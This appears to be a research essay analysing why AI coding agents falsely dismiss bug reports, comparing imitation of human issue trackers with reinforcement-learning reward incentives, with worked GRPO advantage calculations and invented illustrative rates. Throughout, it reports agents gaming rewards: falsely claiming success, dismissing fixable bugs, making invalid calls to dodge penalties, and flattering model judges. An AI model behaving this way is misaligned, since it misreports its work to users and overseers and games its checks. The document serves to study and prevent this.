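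This selection matters because of what a text predictor can learn from it. Let r be the result of the developer's attempt, which the thread usually leaves out. The developer's verdict depends on r. The model sees only the report and the verdict, so it learns an average over the attempts it never saw:

P(verdict | report) = sum over r of P(r | report) × P(verdict | report, r)

The model learns which reports look like the ones people fail to reproduce. This works well for predicting what a maintainer will write, but it is a bad way for an agent to handle a bug, because the agent could run the code and find out. Training on text prediction doesn't correct the mistake, since a model that predicts the verdict directly does just as well at predicting the thread as one that first works out what a test would show.

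The way developers clean the data probably makes this worse. For both StarCoder models, they shortened long comments to 100 lines by cutting out the middle and keeping the last 20 lines. If somebody pasted a long log and wrote a conclusion underneath, this removed much of the log but kept the conclusion. But they also removed comments by bots, which took out some dismissals made without any check, because bots close some stale reports that way.

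Only 3% of non-reproducible bug reports are later marked as fixed, so a model's training data contains many dismissals but few threads in which one turns out to be wrong.

The selection effect should matter less once an agent has run a test and has the failure in its context, because "works for me" would then be an odd reply even on a bug tracker. So imitation should cause false dismissals mainly when the agent has tried little or nothing. If agents often dismissed a bug right after reproducing it, imitation of tracker threads would be a poor explanation.

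### What imitation predicts

Imitation and honest error could both lead agents to dismiss more bug reports when the reports lack reproduction steps, but the invented numbers above suggest a way to tell them apart. If agents are imitating human discussions, leaving out the steps should increase dismissals much more when the task looks like a tracker discussion (15 points in the example) than when it looks like an ordinary coding session (3 points). If the cause is honest error, the increase should be about the same in both settings, provided the agent makes the same checks.

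The prediction about missing steps is also less certain than it seems. The studies of causes give the share of non-reproducible reports that lacked information, but the model learns from the share of reports lacking information that people dismissed. The developers surveyed by Rahman and colleagues also said that they first ask for the missing details, and close the report if nothing arrives within, say, two weeks. So an agent that imitates maintainers should often ask for the steps. If it dismisses vague reports at once and hardly ever asks, it did not learn that from careful maintainers.

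If agents learned the habit from human bug discussions, they should dismiss the same bug more often when it is presented as a numbered issue addressed to a maintainer than as a plain request to fix a function. They should also give roughly the same mix of reasons as human developers, with "a later change probably fixed this" among the most common. A model that has learned the customs of particular projects might dismiss a bug more readily when the report names Firefox than when it names a project whose developers rarely close reports as impossible to reproduce.

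A side result in Ran and colleagues comes closest to testing maintainer-like framing. They asked agents to decide whether each of 442 reports was valid, and let them run commands to check. Some agents received only a general definition of validity. Others also received a list of 13 reasons why maintainers reject reports, such as "cannot be reproduced" or "already fixed". A third version added a checking procedure for each type of report, which for bugs began with trying to reproduce the problem. The table shows how many of the 224 valid reports each agent wrongly rejected, calculated from the paper's accuracy, precision and recall figures.

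| Instructions | GPT-5 | Grok 4 | Qwen3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General definition only | 6 | 0 | 7 |
| With the list of reasons | 32 | 28 | 21 |
| With the list and the checking procedure | 3 | 6 | 8 |

The list of reasons made all three models reject many more valid reports, and the checking procedure brought the number back down. This is weak evidence for imitation. It fits the idea that a maintainer's vocabulary leads agents to dismiss reports, and that the dismissals are false because the agents skip the checking. But an agent told to look for 13 kinds of fault may find them whatever it read in training. The reports also include feature requests and complaints about documentation, and the wrong rejections cover every reason on the list, so only some of these rejections can be false dismissals.

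### The trouble with agents that say yes

The main difficulty for the imitation account is that agents in the same experiment rejected far fewer reports than the maintainers did, even though the task invited them to reject. With only the general definition, GPT-5 rejected about 29% of the 442 reports, Qwen3 23% and Grok 4 17%, while the maintainers had rejected 49%. FixedBench supports this, since its agents often edited code that was already correct. The simplest version of the account, in which a model picks up the maintainers' rate of dismissal along with their phrases, is therefore wrong.

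A defender could reply that a coding session looks more like a pull request than an issue thread. Pull requests supply nearly twice as many tokens as issues in the StarCoder 2 data, and *StarCoder 2 and The Stack v2* says that the developers kept only pull requests that somebody had approved or merged. These always show people changing the code and the project accepting the change. Imitation could then teach needless edits as well as false dismissals.

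That may be true, but if imitation can produce both errors, then seeing either one is very weak evidence about whether imitation caused it. We can test the account only through its predictions about when each error should occur, such as the predicted effect of framing.

The high abstention rates on FixedBench's wrongly fixed tasks fit those claims fairly well. Developers most often close a report as non-reproducible because another change has fixed the bug, and they often infer this from a related patch without checking which change fixed it. One Firefox developer closed a report because the bug no longer appeared and they thought an earlier patch for a different bug had fixed it. Rahman found that people had linked 27% of 1,009 non-reproducible reports to other bugs in the tracker. A wrong fix left in the code could lead an agent to the same conclusion, because it also looks like a patch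 that fixed the bug.

Honest error could produce the same pattern. Still, agents could plausibly have learned the phrases by imitating human text, and perhaps also when to use them. Imitation is a much weaker explanation for how often agents dismiss bugs. Something in later training seems to have pushed agents strongly towards editing code, so a false dismissal now probably requires either an unusually strong cue in the context or a reward that favours it.

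## When a training reward would favour a false dismissal

The main objection to the reward explanation is that a false dismissal should earn no reward from hidden tests. In *FrogNano*, Kim, Shi and colleagues (2026) trained a small coding agent only on tasks whose hidden tests failed on the original program and passed after a correct fix, so the agent could not earn a reward for leaving the program unchanged, whatever it wrote in its final message.

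With such a reward, an agent can expect to score higher by submitting a wild guess than by dismissing the bug, because a doubtful patch might pass. The finished agent's failures on SWE-bench Verified are consistent with this. Only 7% came from stopping too early, and when the agent failed late in a long attempt, it almost always submitted a patch it had already acknowledged to be incomplete.

But even with perfect tests, adding a small penalty for long attempts to the grading may be enough to make it reward dismissals.

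### How a failed attempt can earn a positive advantage

In Mehta and Chen's training runs, a rollout's advantage was its reward minus the average reward of its group. A widely used method called group relative policy optimization (GRPO) also divides by the group's standard deviation, a measure of how widely the rewards are spread. *DAPO* (2025), the report on an open system for training models in mathematics, gives the formula:

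A = (r − mean) / standard deviation

Here r is the reward for one rollout, and the mean and standard deviation are taken over all rollouts of the same task. Training pushes the model towards what it wrote in that rollout if A is positive and away from it if A is negative, and the push is stronger the further A is from zero.

Suppose a model attempts the missing-row bug eight times. Three attempts fix the bug, three submit patches that fail, and two end in a quick false dismissal. Each fix gets a reward of 1 and every other attempt gets 0, so the mean is 0.375 and the standard deviation is 0.484. The normalized reward is (1 − 0.375) / 0.484 = +1.29 for each fix and (0 − 0.375) / 0.484 = −0.77 for each dismissal or failed patch. Training therefore discourages the dismissals, but no more than the failed patches.

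Now suppose all eight attempts fail. Every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero. (The standard deviation is also zero, and Kim and colleagues add a millionth to it to avoid dividing by zero.) Training on this group therefore doesn't change the habit of dismissing bugs.

Finally, suppose that all eight fail again, but the reward subtracts 0.1 from long attempts. The six long attempts to fix the bug each score −0.1, and the two quick dismissals each score 0. The mean is −0.075 and the standard deviation is 0.043, so each dismissal gets +1.73 and each real attempt gets −0.58. Training now pushes the model towards dismissing the bug more strongly than it pushed towards the real fixes in the group where three attempts succeeded.

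The size of the penalty doesn't affect this result. A penalty of 0.001 would also give +1.73, because the division scales any gap up to the same size. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) proves that with pass-or-fail rewards, the overall update from a group is proportional to the group's standard deviation, so it is largest when half the attempts pass and zero when they all pass or all fail. This no longer protects against near-identical attempts once rewards can differ by small fractions. *Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (2026), which is about training models to make recommendations, shows that for groups of eight the division can then greatly magnify a tiny difference. In one of its runs, this apparently made training break down after about 850 steps, though another run with a control on length was stable.

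### Which training methods allow this

A length penalty can favour dismissals in this way only if it applies to failed attempts and the training method keeps groups in which every attempt failed. Published methods differ on both points.

The developers of Kimi k1.5, a reasoning model, did charge failed attempts. *Learn to Reason Efficiently with Adaptive Length-based Reward Shaping* (2025) gives their length term for a wrong answer of length L:

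min(0, 0.5 − (L − shortest) / (longest − shortest))

A wrong answer in the shorter half of the group's range loses nothing, while the longest one loses 0.5. This rule has the same structure as the example above, but the penalty is larger. *ERR+* (2026) uses a similar rule that gives short wrong answers no bonus and penalises long ones.

Those methods are for reasoning problems, but the code editor company Cursor used a length penalty for its coding agent, Composer 2. According to *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), the penalty counts the tokens in the model's thinking, tool use and final message, as well as the number of tool calls and turns. The report mentions no exemption for failed attempts. The penalty rises steeply at first and then flattens, so the first few commands add the most to it, and an agent that stops almost at once avoids that increase. However, Cursor doesn't divide by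 the standard deviation, because doing so would magnify small differences in behaviour when all attempts are equally correct. Without the division, each dismissal in the example would still gain, but it would get +0.075 instead of +1.73, while a real fix in the group with three successes would get +0.625.

*Long-Horizon RL Needs Muon* (2026) describes another software agent, trained with a pass-or-fail reward and penalties for overlong messages and for certain errors from tools and commands. An agent can avoid the error penalties by running nothing. This could matter for bug reports if a failing reproduction script counts as one of those errors, since reproducing a bug means making something fail.

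Other methods prevent this. *DAPO* discards groups in which all attempts are right or all are wrong, based on correctness alone, so a length penalty can't keep an all-wrong group in training. Kim and colleagues do the same and also penalise only successful attempts for length. *Towards Flash Thinking via Decoupled Advantage Policy Optimization* (2025) likewise sets the length term to zero for wrong answers. *SWE-Master* (2026) halves the reward when an agent submits a patch only because it has hit a resource limit. A failed attempt gets zero with or without this discount, so the discount doesn't favour failing early.

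Discarding all-wrong groups is not quite enough if failed attempts in the remaining groups are still penalised for length. Suppose one of the eight attempts fixes the bug, five fail after long work, and two are quick dismissals. If all six long attempts, including the fix, lose 0.1 for length, the dismissals get an advantage of −0.15 and the long failures get −0.46, so training discourages long failed attempts more than quick dismissals. If the penalty were more than a sixth of the reward for a fix, the dismissals would get a positive advantage even in this group.

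Developers have reasons unrelated to false dismissals for not penalising the length of failed attempts. *Your Models Have Thought Enough* (2025) compared rewarding brevity only in correct answers with rewarding it in all answers. The second gave lower accuracy and, surprisingly, longer outputs. So a developer who is only trying to build a good model may well remove this incentive for false dismissals without intending to. But we can't assume that every developer has done so. Length pressure is common in large training runs, and *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), for example, reports that a "length constraint reward model" limited its model's performance.

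### Other ways for a dismissal to score

Gloaguen and colleagues suspect that reinforcement learning includes too few tasks where the right answer is to change nothing. Adding stale bug reports would be a natural way to reduce needless edits, but it could also teach false dismissals. Suppose a share s of the training reports are stale, any edit to correct code scores zero, and the agent fixes a real bug with probability p. An agent that can't tell the two kinds of report apart scores s on average if it always dismisses, and (1 − s)p if it always edits. Dismissing scores higher when s is greater than p / (1 + p), which is 20% for an agent that fixes a quarter of real bugs. An agent that checks whether the bug still occurs can do better than either, so stale reports encourage blind dismissal only if checking is difficult or takes a lot of time or compute.

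Sometimes the hidden tests pass on the broken program. Kim and colleagues screen for this, but tests for an intermittent bug could fail during screening and pass during training. A dismissal would then score 1, as would any patch that breaks nothing. The dismissal gains an advantage only if other attempts break something. If six of eight attempts pass and two fail this way, each dismissal gets an advantage of +0.58. Developers often fail to reproduce intermittent bugs too, so agents trained this way would learn to dismiss some of the same bugs that people dismiss.

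A training reward can also favour a false dismissal if some attempts are never scored. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes how Cursor trains its Composer model with rewards based on real users' reactions. At first, Cursor discarded examples in which the model made an invalid tool call. The model learned to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail, because it then never received a negative reward. Cursor fixed this by counting those calls as negative examples. If a developer discarded attempts without a patch because there was nothing to test, a model could avoid negative rewards in the same way by dismissing bugs it was unlikely to fix.

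The same account describes what seems to be the closest published case to a reward that trains a model to dismiss bugs. Part of Composer's reward came from the edits it made. The model learned to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions, since it wasn't penalised for code it hadn't written, and Cursor had to change the reward to stop editing rates from collapsing. Clarifying questions are honest and often useful, so this behaviour is related to false dismissal but isn't an example of it. It does show that a reward can train a working coding agent to leave code alone to avoid a penalty.

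Rewards based on people's reactions have another weakness, because people may like a confident ending. Cursor measures improvement partly by how often users send a dissatisfied follow-up, which fell by 3.13% in one comparison, and how often the agent's edits stay in the code. Someone who has just read that a bug is already fixed has no reason to complain until the bug reappears, and if the agent made no edits, the user has none to undo.

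### When dismissing pays better than trying

All these routes come down to one comparison. Let q be the probability that the grader accepts a false dismissal, and p the probability that the agent solves the task if it tries. An accepted answer scores 1 and a rejected one scores 0. If a share d of the rollouts end in a dismissal, the average reward is

mean = d × q + (1 − d) × p

and the average dismissal differs from it by

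q − mean = (1 − d) × (q − p)

So dismissals earn more reward than average, and training makes them more common, exactly when q is greater than p. How common they already are affects how strongly training changes their frequency, but not whether it raises or lowers it.

If the hidden tests are sound, q is zero and a false dismissal earns no reward. If the grader accepts one false dismissal in five, the agent still does better by trying to fix a bug it can fix 70% of the time. But on a bug it can fix only 5% of the time, dismissing earns four times as much reward on average as trying.

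If the reward penalises trying by c more than dismissing, it favours dismissing whenever q is greater than p − c, rather than only when q is greater than p. In the all-fail example, q and p are both zero and c is 0.1, so the reward favours dismissing.

But a grader that wrongly accepts dismissals probably accepts some failed fixes too, so a dismissal has to be accepted more often before it earns more than trying. If the grader accepts a failed fix with probability f, trying earns p + (1 − p) × f on average. When p is 5% and f is 30%, that is 33.5%, which is better than a dismissal with a 20% chance of being accepted. Training with such a grader may therefore teach an agent to claim "I fixed it" when it hasn't, while false dismissals stay rare.

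The choice of tasks also matters. For most of the training, Kim and colleagues picked tasks that the current model solved about half the time. On those tasks, a grader would have to accept more than half of all false dismissals before dismissing a bug earned more reward on average than trying to fix it.

### Graders that believe the agent's report

How large q might be depends on the grader. Yang and colleagues draw on two other studies when they warn about graders that reward the report instead of the work. One study measures what such graders accept as true, and the other describes what happened when developers trained a model against such a grader.

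Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, studied agents that claim to have completed a task when they haven't. Most of the evidence comes from simulated customer service, where a database shows whether, say, a refund went through. Five language models read each attempt and judged whether the agent had succeeded. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, none scored above 0.65 at telling false claims of success from real ones, even when the prompt contained the full specification of the task.

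The judges seemed to rely on confident wording. Three of them estimated a probability of failure 0.27 to 0.36 lower when the closing message used phrases such as "has been processed" than when it admitted failure, whatever had actually happened. When Advani rewrote honest admissions of failure in a confident style, the judges changed their verdict in roughly 20 to 25% of cases. Judges can be expected to notice failures that agents admit, but using such a judge as a training reward would reward agents for not admitting them.

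This suggests that a reward from judges like Advani's should favour the false dismissal "This is already fixed" over "I could not reproduce this". The first sounds like finished work, while the second sounds more like the admissions of failure that those judges marked down.

Advani also tested judges on tasks with personal apps, where the agents wrote no closing message. On these tasks, the judges treated longer sequences of actions as a sign of success. A grader with that bias would mark down an agent that dismissed a bug after two commands, but might accept the dismissal if the agent had run forty irrelevant commands first.

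*Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) shows that a model can learn to exploit such a judge during training. Its developers trained a model to predict what a computer environment, such as a terminal, would return after an agent's action. Another model scored most of the predictions for qualities such as factual accuracy. During reinforcement learning, the trained model began adding praise to its predictions, such as "operation completed successfully with all fields correctly populated", which raised its scores without improving the predictions. The developers then added rule-based checks that marked predictions right or wrong, required exact matches where the output had only one correct form, and separated the prediction from the rest of the model's text before the judge saw it. The model was simulating an environment, not fixing bugs, but it learned its reassuring phrases from the reward, as coding agents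 would learn false dismissals under the reward explanation.

Some judges are much harder to fool. Yang and colleagues cite an experiment in which persuasive replies with no task-specific content won less than 1% of comparisons judged by a version of GPT-4. Advani's judges are also older models. In a more recent test, Yang and colleagues gave GPT-6 Astra real agents' reports and the records of their work. It caught 59.7% of unfaithful claims when simply asked to find them, and 87.0% when given detailed guidance on what to check. If false dismissals are about as hard to spot as other unfaithful claims, q would be roughly 40% with the simple request and 13% with the guidance. Even 13% is higher than an agent's chance of fixing a really difficult bug.

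It is less clear how often such judges decide the reward for fixing bugs. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) says that its developers used fixed rules to reward mathematics, coding and logic, and avoided learned reward models for reasoning tasks because models tend to exploit them in large-scale training. Cursor, by contrast, adds rewards for communication and coding style to Composer 2's training. A reward for good communication could slightly favour a confident dismissal, but only if it outweighed the reward lost by failing the tests, or if every attempt at the bug failed them.

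### What the reward explanation predicts

If the reward favours dismissal when q is greater than p, agents should dismiss more of the bugs they are unlikely to fix. Honest error would produce a similar pattern, because bugs that are hard to fix are often hard to reproduce too. The two explanations predict different behaviour on bugs that are easy to reproduce but hard to fix. Suppose a one-line script shows the missing row every time, but fixing the bug means redesigning how the library writes files. An agent that makes honest errors should confirm this bug and then struggle to fix it. An agent that imitates tracker discussions should also rarely dismiss it once the command output shows the failure. An agent whose reward favoured dismissing hard bugs might dismiss it anyway, or avoid running the script.

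That requires the agent to predict which bugs it will fail to fix. Jackson and colleagues report that Composer sent broken requests on tasks it was likely to fail, which suggests that models can do this to some extent.

The existing evidence on difficulty doesn't favour the reward explanation, however. GPT-5 submitted a patch in every run of Mehta's main experiment, although most of those patches failed, so frequent failure did not make it give up. Advani found that on the tasks with personal apps, false claims of success made up 88.2% of failures at the easiest level and 70.1% at the hardest. The agents in that test ran on older models, and claiming success is not the same as dismissing a bug. Hard tasks also produce more failures, so false claims may still make up a larger share of all attempts there. But these results don't suggest that agents give up mainly when a task is hard.

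Pass-or-fail rewards penalise each dismissal least on hard bugs. If k of eight attempts succeed, a dismissal's advantage is −√(k / (8 − k)), which is −2.65 when seven succeed and −0.38 when only one does. However, *Learning from Hard Prompts* (2026) shows that discarding groups whose attempts are all right or all wrong, as *DAPO* does, strengthens the push away from wrong answers on hard tasks much more than the push towards right ones. This should help to remove dismissals on hard bugs where some attempts succeed.

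The reward explanation also predicts that false dismissals become more common during reinforcement learning, at least while q is greater than p. As the agent improves, p rises, and the reward stops favouring dismissal on one group of bugs after another. The rate of false dismissals could therefore rise early in training and fall later, so comparing only the first and last checkpoints might miss the effect.

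Its most distinctive prediction is that false dismissals depend on what the grader scored:

| What decided the reward | What false dismissals should look like |
|---|---|
| Sound hidden tests only | Rarer after training, especially on bugs the agent can sometimes fix |
| Hidden tests, with a charge for long failures | More common on bugs the agent can't fix, and made after very few commands |
| A model that reads the final report | Confident, and more often "already fixed" than "could not reproduce" |
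| Users' reactions | More common when the user can't quickly check the claim |

Imitation and honest error give no reason to expect these differences between models trained on the same text and working on the same bugs. Training could produce them even in agents with no idea how their grader works, because it can strengthen a habit that happened to score well. Experiments on reward-seeking test a separate question, whether a model acts on beliefs about its grader.

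### Rewarded habits and habits that nothing corrected

A model may still falsely dismiss bugs after reinforcement learning even if the reward never favoured the habit. If it dismisses only bugs it never manages to fix, all its attempts at those bugs fail, so every advantage is zero and training doesn't directly change the habit.

Such groups are common. If a model fixes a bug 5% of the time, all eight attempts fail in 66% of groups. *DLER* (2025), which trained models under a strict length limit, found that early in training about half of the problems had no success in 16 attempts, mostly because the answers were too long. *Reinforce-Ada* (2025) points out that methods like *DAPO* discard hard problems in particular and train mostly on those of medium difficulty. Penalties for dismissing easier bugs may carry over to hard ones, but how far is an open question.

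A habit that training never corrects can still become more common, so an increase doesn't prove that the reward favoured it. Suppose each attempt ends in a fix, a failed patch or a dismissal, and dismissals never get a score. Training makes fixes more likely and failed patches less likely, and since the three probabilities must add up to one, the share of dismissals can change too. In a simple model with one adjustable number for each outcome, dismissals become more common whenever failed patches outnumber fixes. Composer's broken requests may have spread this way, since they avoided a negative reward but never earned a positive one.

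*Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) offers a better test than a before-and-after comparison. Yao, Wang and colleagues trained models to answer safe questions about images and refuse risky ones, with a reward that strongly favoured refusal. In their smallest model, 42.6% of outputs exploited the reward, and 48.1% did so when the right decision was ambiguous. Adding a check against reference answers reduced these figures to 25.5% and 30.6%.

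To find out whether training had created these failures, they looked only at cases where the model's output scored higher after reinforcement learning than before. In several settings, exploiting the reward was even more common in these cases than overall, so the gains in reward came disproportionately from bad answers. Researchers could do the same for bug reports by counting false dismissals among the tasks where reinforcement learning raised the model's score. If false dismissals are more common there than overall, the reward probably favoured them.

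A developer with access to the training logs could check more directly by averaging the advantages of the rollouts that ended in a false dismissal. A clearly positive average would mean the reward taught or strengthened the habit. If nearly all the advantages were zero or missing, the training never corrected the habit, and the developer would need to add scored tasks where real fixes earn more reward than false dismissals. A negative average would mean the reward discouraged false dismissals and the remaining ones have another cause.

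## How imitation and reward can act together

A training reward mostly strengthens things a model already does at least occasionally. A model could have learned to wrongly dismiss bugs from human bug discussions, and a reward could then have made it do so more often. Rewarded answers can also become text to imitate, because developers sometimes use them as training examples for the next model. In either case, text and reward both contribute, and the useful question is how much less often the model would wrongly dismiss bugs if a developer changed one of them.

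### Reward can select a pattern that text supplied

Outsiders rarely know what text a model was trained on, so they can't easily tell whether reinforcement learning created a habit or the model already had it. In *Echo Chamber*, Zhao, Pehlevan and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem by training their own models from scratch, with 150 million and 1 billion parameters. The training text included up to three collections of solved maths problems, each in a recognisable format. TinyGSM puts every solution in a Python function with a fixed name, OpenMathInstruct1 wraps its code in special tags, and OpenMathInstruct2 uses ordinary sentences. The researchers then applied reinforcement learning on grade-school maths problems, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, regardless of format.

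A small model trained on all three collections switched almost entirely to the TinyGSM format during its first pass through the problems. Its largest jump in accuracy came at the same time.

In most runs, the model ended up using the format that had given the most accurate answers at the start. One small model began with 62% of its answers in the OpenMathInstruct1 format and 28% in the TinyGSM format, but its TinyGSM answers were more accurate, and it ended up using that format. A new model, trained on text with twice as much OpenMathInstruct1, began with a similar mix. Its TinyGSM answers were again more accurate, but it ended up using the OpenMathInstruct1 format, and its overall accuracy fell. A larger model trained on all three collections settled on ordinary sentences, which had been its rarest format. So even a perfect count of dismissals in a base model's replies might not predict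 whether they continue after reinforcement learning.

Training with rewards also made outputs more uniform in details that did not affect the reward. A model pretrained only on TinyGSM gradually came to use one kind of quotation mark. A stock phrase such as "works for me" could spread in the same way if it appears in answers that score well for some other reason.

Reinforcement learning doesn't always settle on a single pattern, as it did with these maths problems. If it did so for bug fixing, a mostly sound grader should eliminate dismissals, since attempted fixes would earn more on most bugs. In *Select and Improve*, Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026) gave a model two kinds of arithmetic puzzles. Some ask for the result of a series of steps, which suits working forwards. Others give the result and ask for the starting number, which suits working backwards. The researchers first trained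 copies of the model on examples that worked only forwards, only backwards, or in a random mix of the two, and then applied reinforcement learning on longer puzzles.

At first, the copy that had seen both methods chose between them at random. Within about 40 training steps it learned to match the method to the puzzle, and by the end its accuracy on the longer puzzles rose from 47.0% to 95.7%. The forwards-only copy barely improved (57.0% to 58.3%). The backwards-only copy went from 24.5% to 50.8%, but all of the gain was on puzzles that suited its method. Neither of these two copies discovered the method it had not seen.

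These results are compatible with those of Zhao and colleagues, whose problems were all of one kind. Bug reports are probably more like the puzzles, because the best response varies from one to the next. An agent could then learn to attempt a fix on most reports and dismiss the kinds on which dismissing scored better. This could explain the agents that nearly always submit a patch for an untouched bug but often leave a wrong fix in place, although honest error could explain them too. The agent would also have to recognise which kind of report it has, and a recent patch in the project's history is much easier to spot than a bug that will be hard to fix.

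Krishnamurthy and colleagues also varied the mix of puzzles. When 75% or 90% of the puzzles suited working forwards, the share of answers that worked forwards rose to match, even though the model had learned to match methods to puzzles in the same way. Similarly, an agent could dismiss a larger share of bug reports overall because it receives more of the kind it tends to dismiss, so its dismissal rates before and after training should be compared on the same set of bugs.

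### When the reward needs the text

The best evidence that the effect of reward can depend on imitation comes from a study of helpful habits. In *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025) trained two models on Countdown, a game of combining given numbers to reach a target. With identical reinforcement learning, Qwen-2.5-3B reached about 60% accuracy and Llama-3.2-3B about 30%. Before this training, Qwen already tended to check its results and abandon failing approaches, while Llama seldom did either.

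The researchers then trained one copy of Llama on 8.3 million tokens of mathematical text rich in such habits, and another copy on the same amount of text with very few of them. After the same reinforcement learning, the copy trained on the richer text did about as well as Qwen, and the other improved little. Both copies had the same reward, so the difference must come from the text, but the text had its effect through the reward.

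In a related experiment, the researchers gave Llama worked examples that showed four habits. Reinforcement learning then strengthened checking and backtracking, and weakened setting subgoals and working backwards from the target. Examples with wrong answers prepared the model just as well as examples with right ones. If the same is true of dismissing bugs, an agent would pick up the habit from maintainers in the training text, then keep or lose it depending on what training rewarded. It may matter little whether those maintainers were right.

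Bansal, Mohri and colleagues (2026), in *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*, found a similar dependence on a larger scale. Adding 10 billion tokens of text rich in mathematics and reasoning to a 1-billion-parameter model's training greatly increased its later gains from reinforcement learning on hard maths problems, while making the model four times larger did not.

They also found that reinforcement learning narrowed a model's range of solutions only when it followed instruction tuning. Applied directly to a base model, it improved both the first attempt and the chance of at least one success in 32 attempts. They suspect the narrowing occurs because instruction tuning has already shown the model solutions to the same problems. This could also explain the narrowing in *Echo Chamber*, where the models had read solutions to problems derived from the ones used for reinforcement learning. The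 effect of a reward on false dismissals therefore depends on the instruction tuning before it. The same reward might make dismissing a bug the standard reply in one model but leave it as one reply among many in another.

A model can also stumble on a dismissal more easily than on a careful reproduction. Qu (2026), in *Primitives and Paths*, trained small models on tasks that combine several simple skills. Some models performed every skill reliably but still failed to improve, because they never produced a complete solution for the reward to strengthen. A modest amount of training on complete solutions fixed this. Issue trackers are full of one-sentence dismissals but seldom show the many steps, in the right order, needed to reproduce a bug. A weak agent could therefore be capable of each step and still produce far more dismissals than finished reproductions during training.

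None of this makes human text necessary. Clay and colleagues found that rewards with partial credit can teach behaviour that was almost absent at the start of training, and a model that had never read an issue tracker could presumably still write "this is already fixed".

### Imitation can pass on what reward produced

The best-documented case of a reward's side effect turning up in later training examples involves goblins. Starting with GPT-5.1, OpenAI's models mentioned goblins, gremlins and other creatures more and more often in their metaphors. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how the company traced the habit. Its steps would work for other habits too:

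1. Measure the habit across versions. After the launch of GPT-5.1, use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% and use of "gremlin" by 52%. GPT-5.4 brought a bigger increase.
2. Find out where it is concentrated. Users could choose a "Nerdy" personality, whose instructions asked for playful language. It produced 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of the goblin mentions, which works out at about 78 times as many mentions per response as in the rest of ChatGPT.
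3. Compare rewards on the same task. OpenAI took outputs from reinforcement learning and compared those that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with others that answered the same problem without them. The reward for the Nerdy style tended to score the creature words higher in 76.2% of the datasets.
4. Track the habit where the reward did not apply. Over the course of training, mentions rose by nearly the same proportion without the Nerdy instructions as with them, though only outputs with the instructions earned the reward.
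5. Search the next model's training examples. Many of the instruction-tuning examples for GPT-5.5 contained the two words. The search also exposed raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons as verbal tics, while most of the frogs were legitimate.
6. Remove the suspected causes. OpenAI withdrew the personality, dropped the reward that favoured goblins and filtered creature words out of the training data.

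OpenAI infers a loop from this. The reward favours a playful style, and some of the playful answers mention goblins, so the model mentions goblins more often. Developers then reuse its outputs as instruction-tuning examples, and training on those makes the model even more likely to use the word. GPT-5.5 never launched with the Nerdy personality, yet it mentioned goblins more than GPT-5.4 had.

The evidence for the reward's role is fairly strong, because step 3 compares answers to the same problem. The evidence for imitation is weaker, because although GPT-5.5 could have learned the habit from the goblins in the examples, OpenAI describes no model trained without those examples. GPT-5.5 also began training before OpenAI had found the cause, so the old reward may still have affected it directly. OpenAI removed the reward and filtered the data together, so even if goblins disappeared completely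 from later models, that wouldn't show which change was responsible.

### Whether dismissals could spread like goblins

A developer with training logs could follow the same steps for false dismissals. The main difficulty is that a text search can find "goblin" but can't separate false uses of "could not reproduce" from true ones. The reward comparison in step 3 should therefore use tasks where hidden tests have already shown that the bug is present.

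Step 4 matters because a habit may spread beyond the tasks on which it was rewarded. Suppose a reward raises false dismissals of very hard bugs from 10% to 30%. With the same proportional increase, false dismissals of easy bugs might rise from 1% to 3%, even though no grader ever preferred dismissing an easy bug. Sound tests on easy bugs would counteract this spread, whereas nothing seems to have counteracted the spread of goblins into ordinary conversations.

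False dismissals would also be less likely than goblins to get into the next model's training examples. A goblin does no harm to an otherwise good answer. A false dismissal usually means the task has failed, so a developer who reuses only attempts that pass hidden tests would discard it. It would get through if the tests were faulty, or if a model chose the examples by reading the agent's final reports.

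Correct dismissals in the training data could also cause trouble. Suppose a developer adds thousands of examples in which a report is out of date and the agent rightly replies that the bug is already fixed. If the agent in those examples usually only skims the project's history, the next model can learn the reply without learning to test the program, just like a model trained on maintainers' one-line comments.

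The layout of such examples could matter too. *Chunky Post-Training* (Murray, Qi and colleagues, 2026) describes how models pick up accidental patterns from the many separate datasets that developers use after pre-training. As a result, a model can reject true facts when a question comes in a particular format. By analogy, if nearly all the out-of-date reports in the examples began with a version number, an agent might learn to dismiss reports that begin that way.

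Murray and colleagues built a tool that traces such failures to specific training data, and used it on the open model Tülu 3. *Probe-Based Data Attribution* (2026) does something similar by comparing a model's internal activity before and after preference tuning. It traced an unwanted behaviour in OLMo 2, another open model, to contaminated preference data. Researchers outside the large companies could use such tools to look for the examples behind false dismissals.

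If agents post their dismissals in public issue trackers, later base models may be pre-trained on them alongside the human ones. A filter for bot comments, like StarCoder's, could easily miss comments that an agent posts from a person's account.

### Three quantities to measure

When text and reward act together, asking which of them is the cause has no good answer. But we can ask what would happen to the rate of false dismissals if a developer changed one, the other or both. This takes four versions of the same agent, which differ in whether the training text contains human dismissals and whether the reward has a feature that favours dismissing. Here are some invented rates:

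| Training text | Reward without the feature | Reward with the feature |
|---|---|---|
| Without human dismissals | 1% | 2.9% |
| With human dismissals | 10% | 25% |

Call the four rates p(neither), p(reward), p(text) and p(both), according to which of the two influences is present. The three quantities are then:

effect of removing the text = p(both) − p(reward)

effect of changing the reward = p(both) − p(text)

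joint part = p(both) − p(text) − p(reward) + p(neither)

In the example, removing the text lowers the rate by 22.1 percentage points, and changing the reward lowers it by 15. The text alone adds 9 points to the 1% that occurs anyway, and the reward alone adds 1.9. The other 13.1 points of the full 24-point increase are the joint part, which appears only when both influences are present.

The effects of the two changes add up to 37.1 points, more than the 24 there are to remove, because either change eliminates the joint part and the sum counts it twice. One researcher could truthfully report that the text accounts for 92% of the increase, and another that the reward accounts for 63%. The developer can compare how much each change achieves and how much work it takes. Changing the reward has the smaller effect here, but it would still remove more than half of the false dismissals without repeating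 pre-training.

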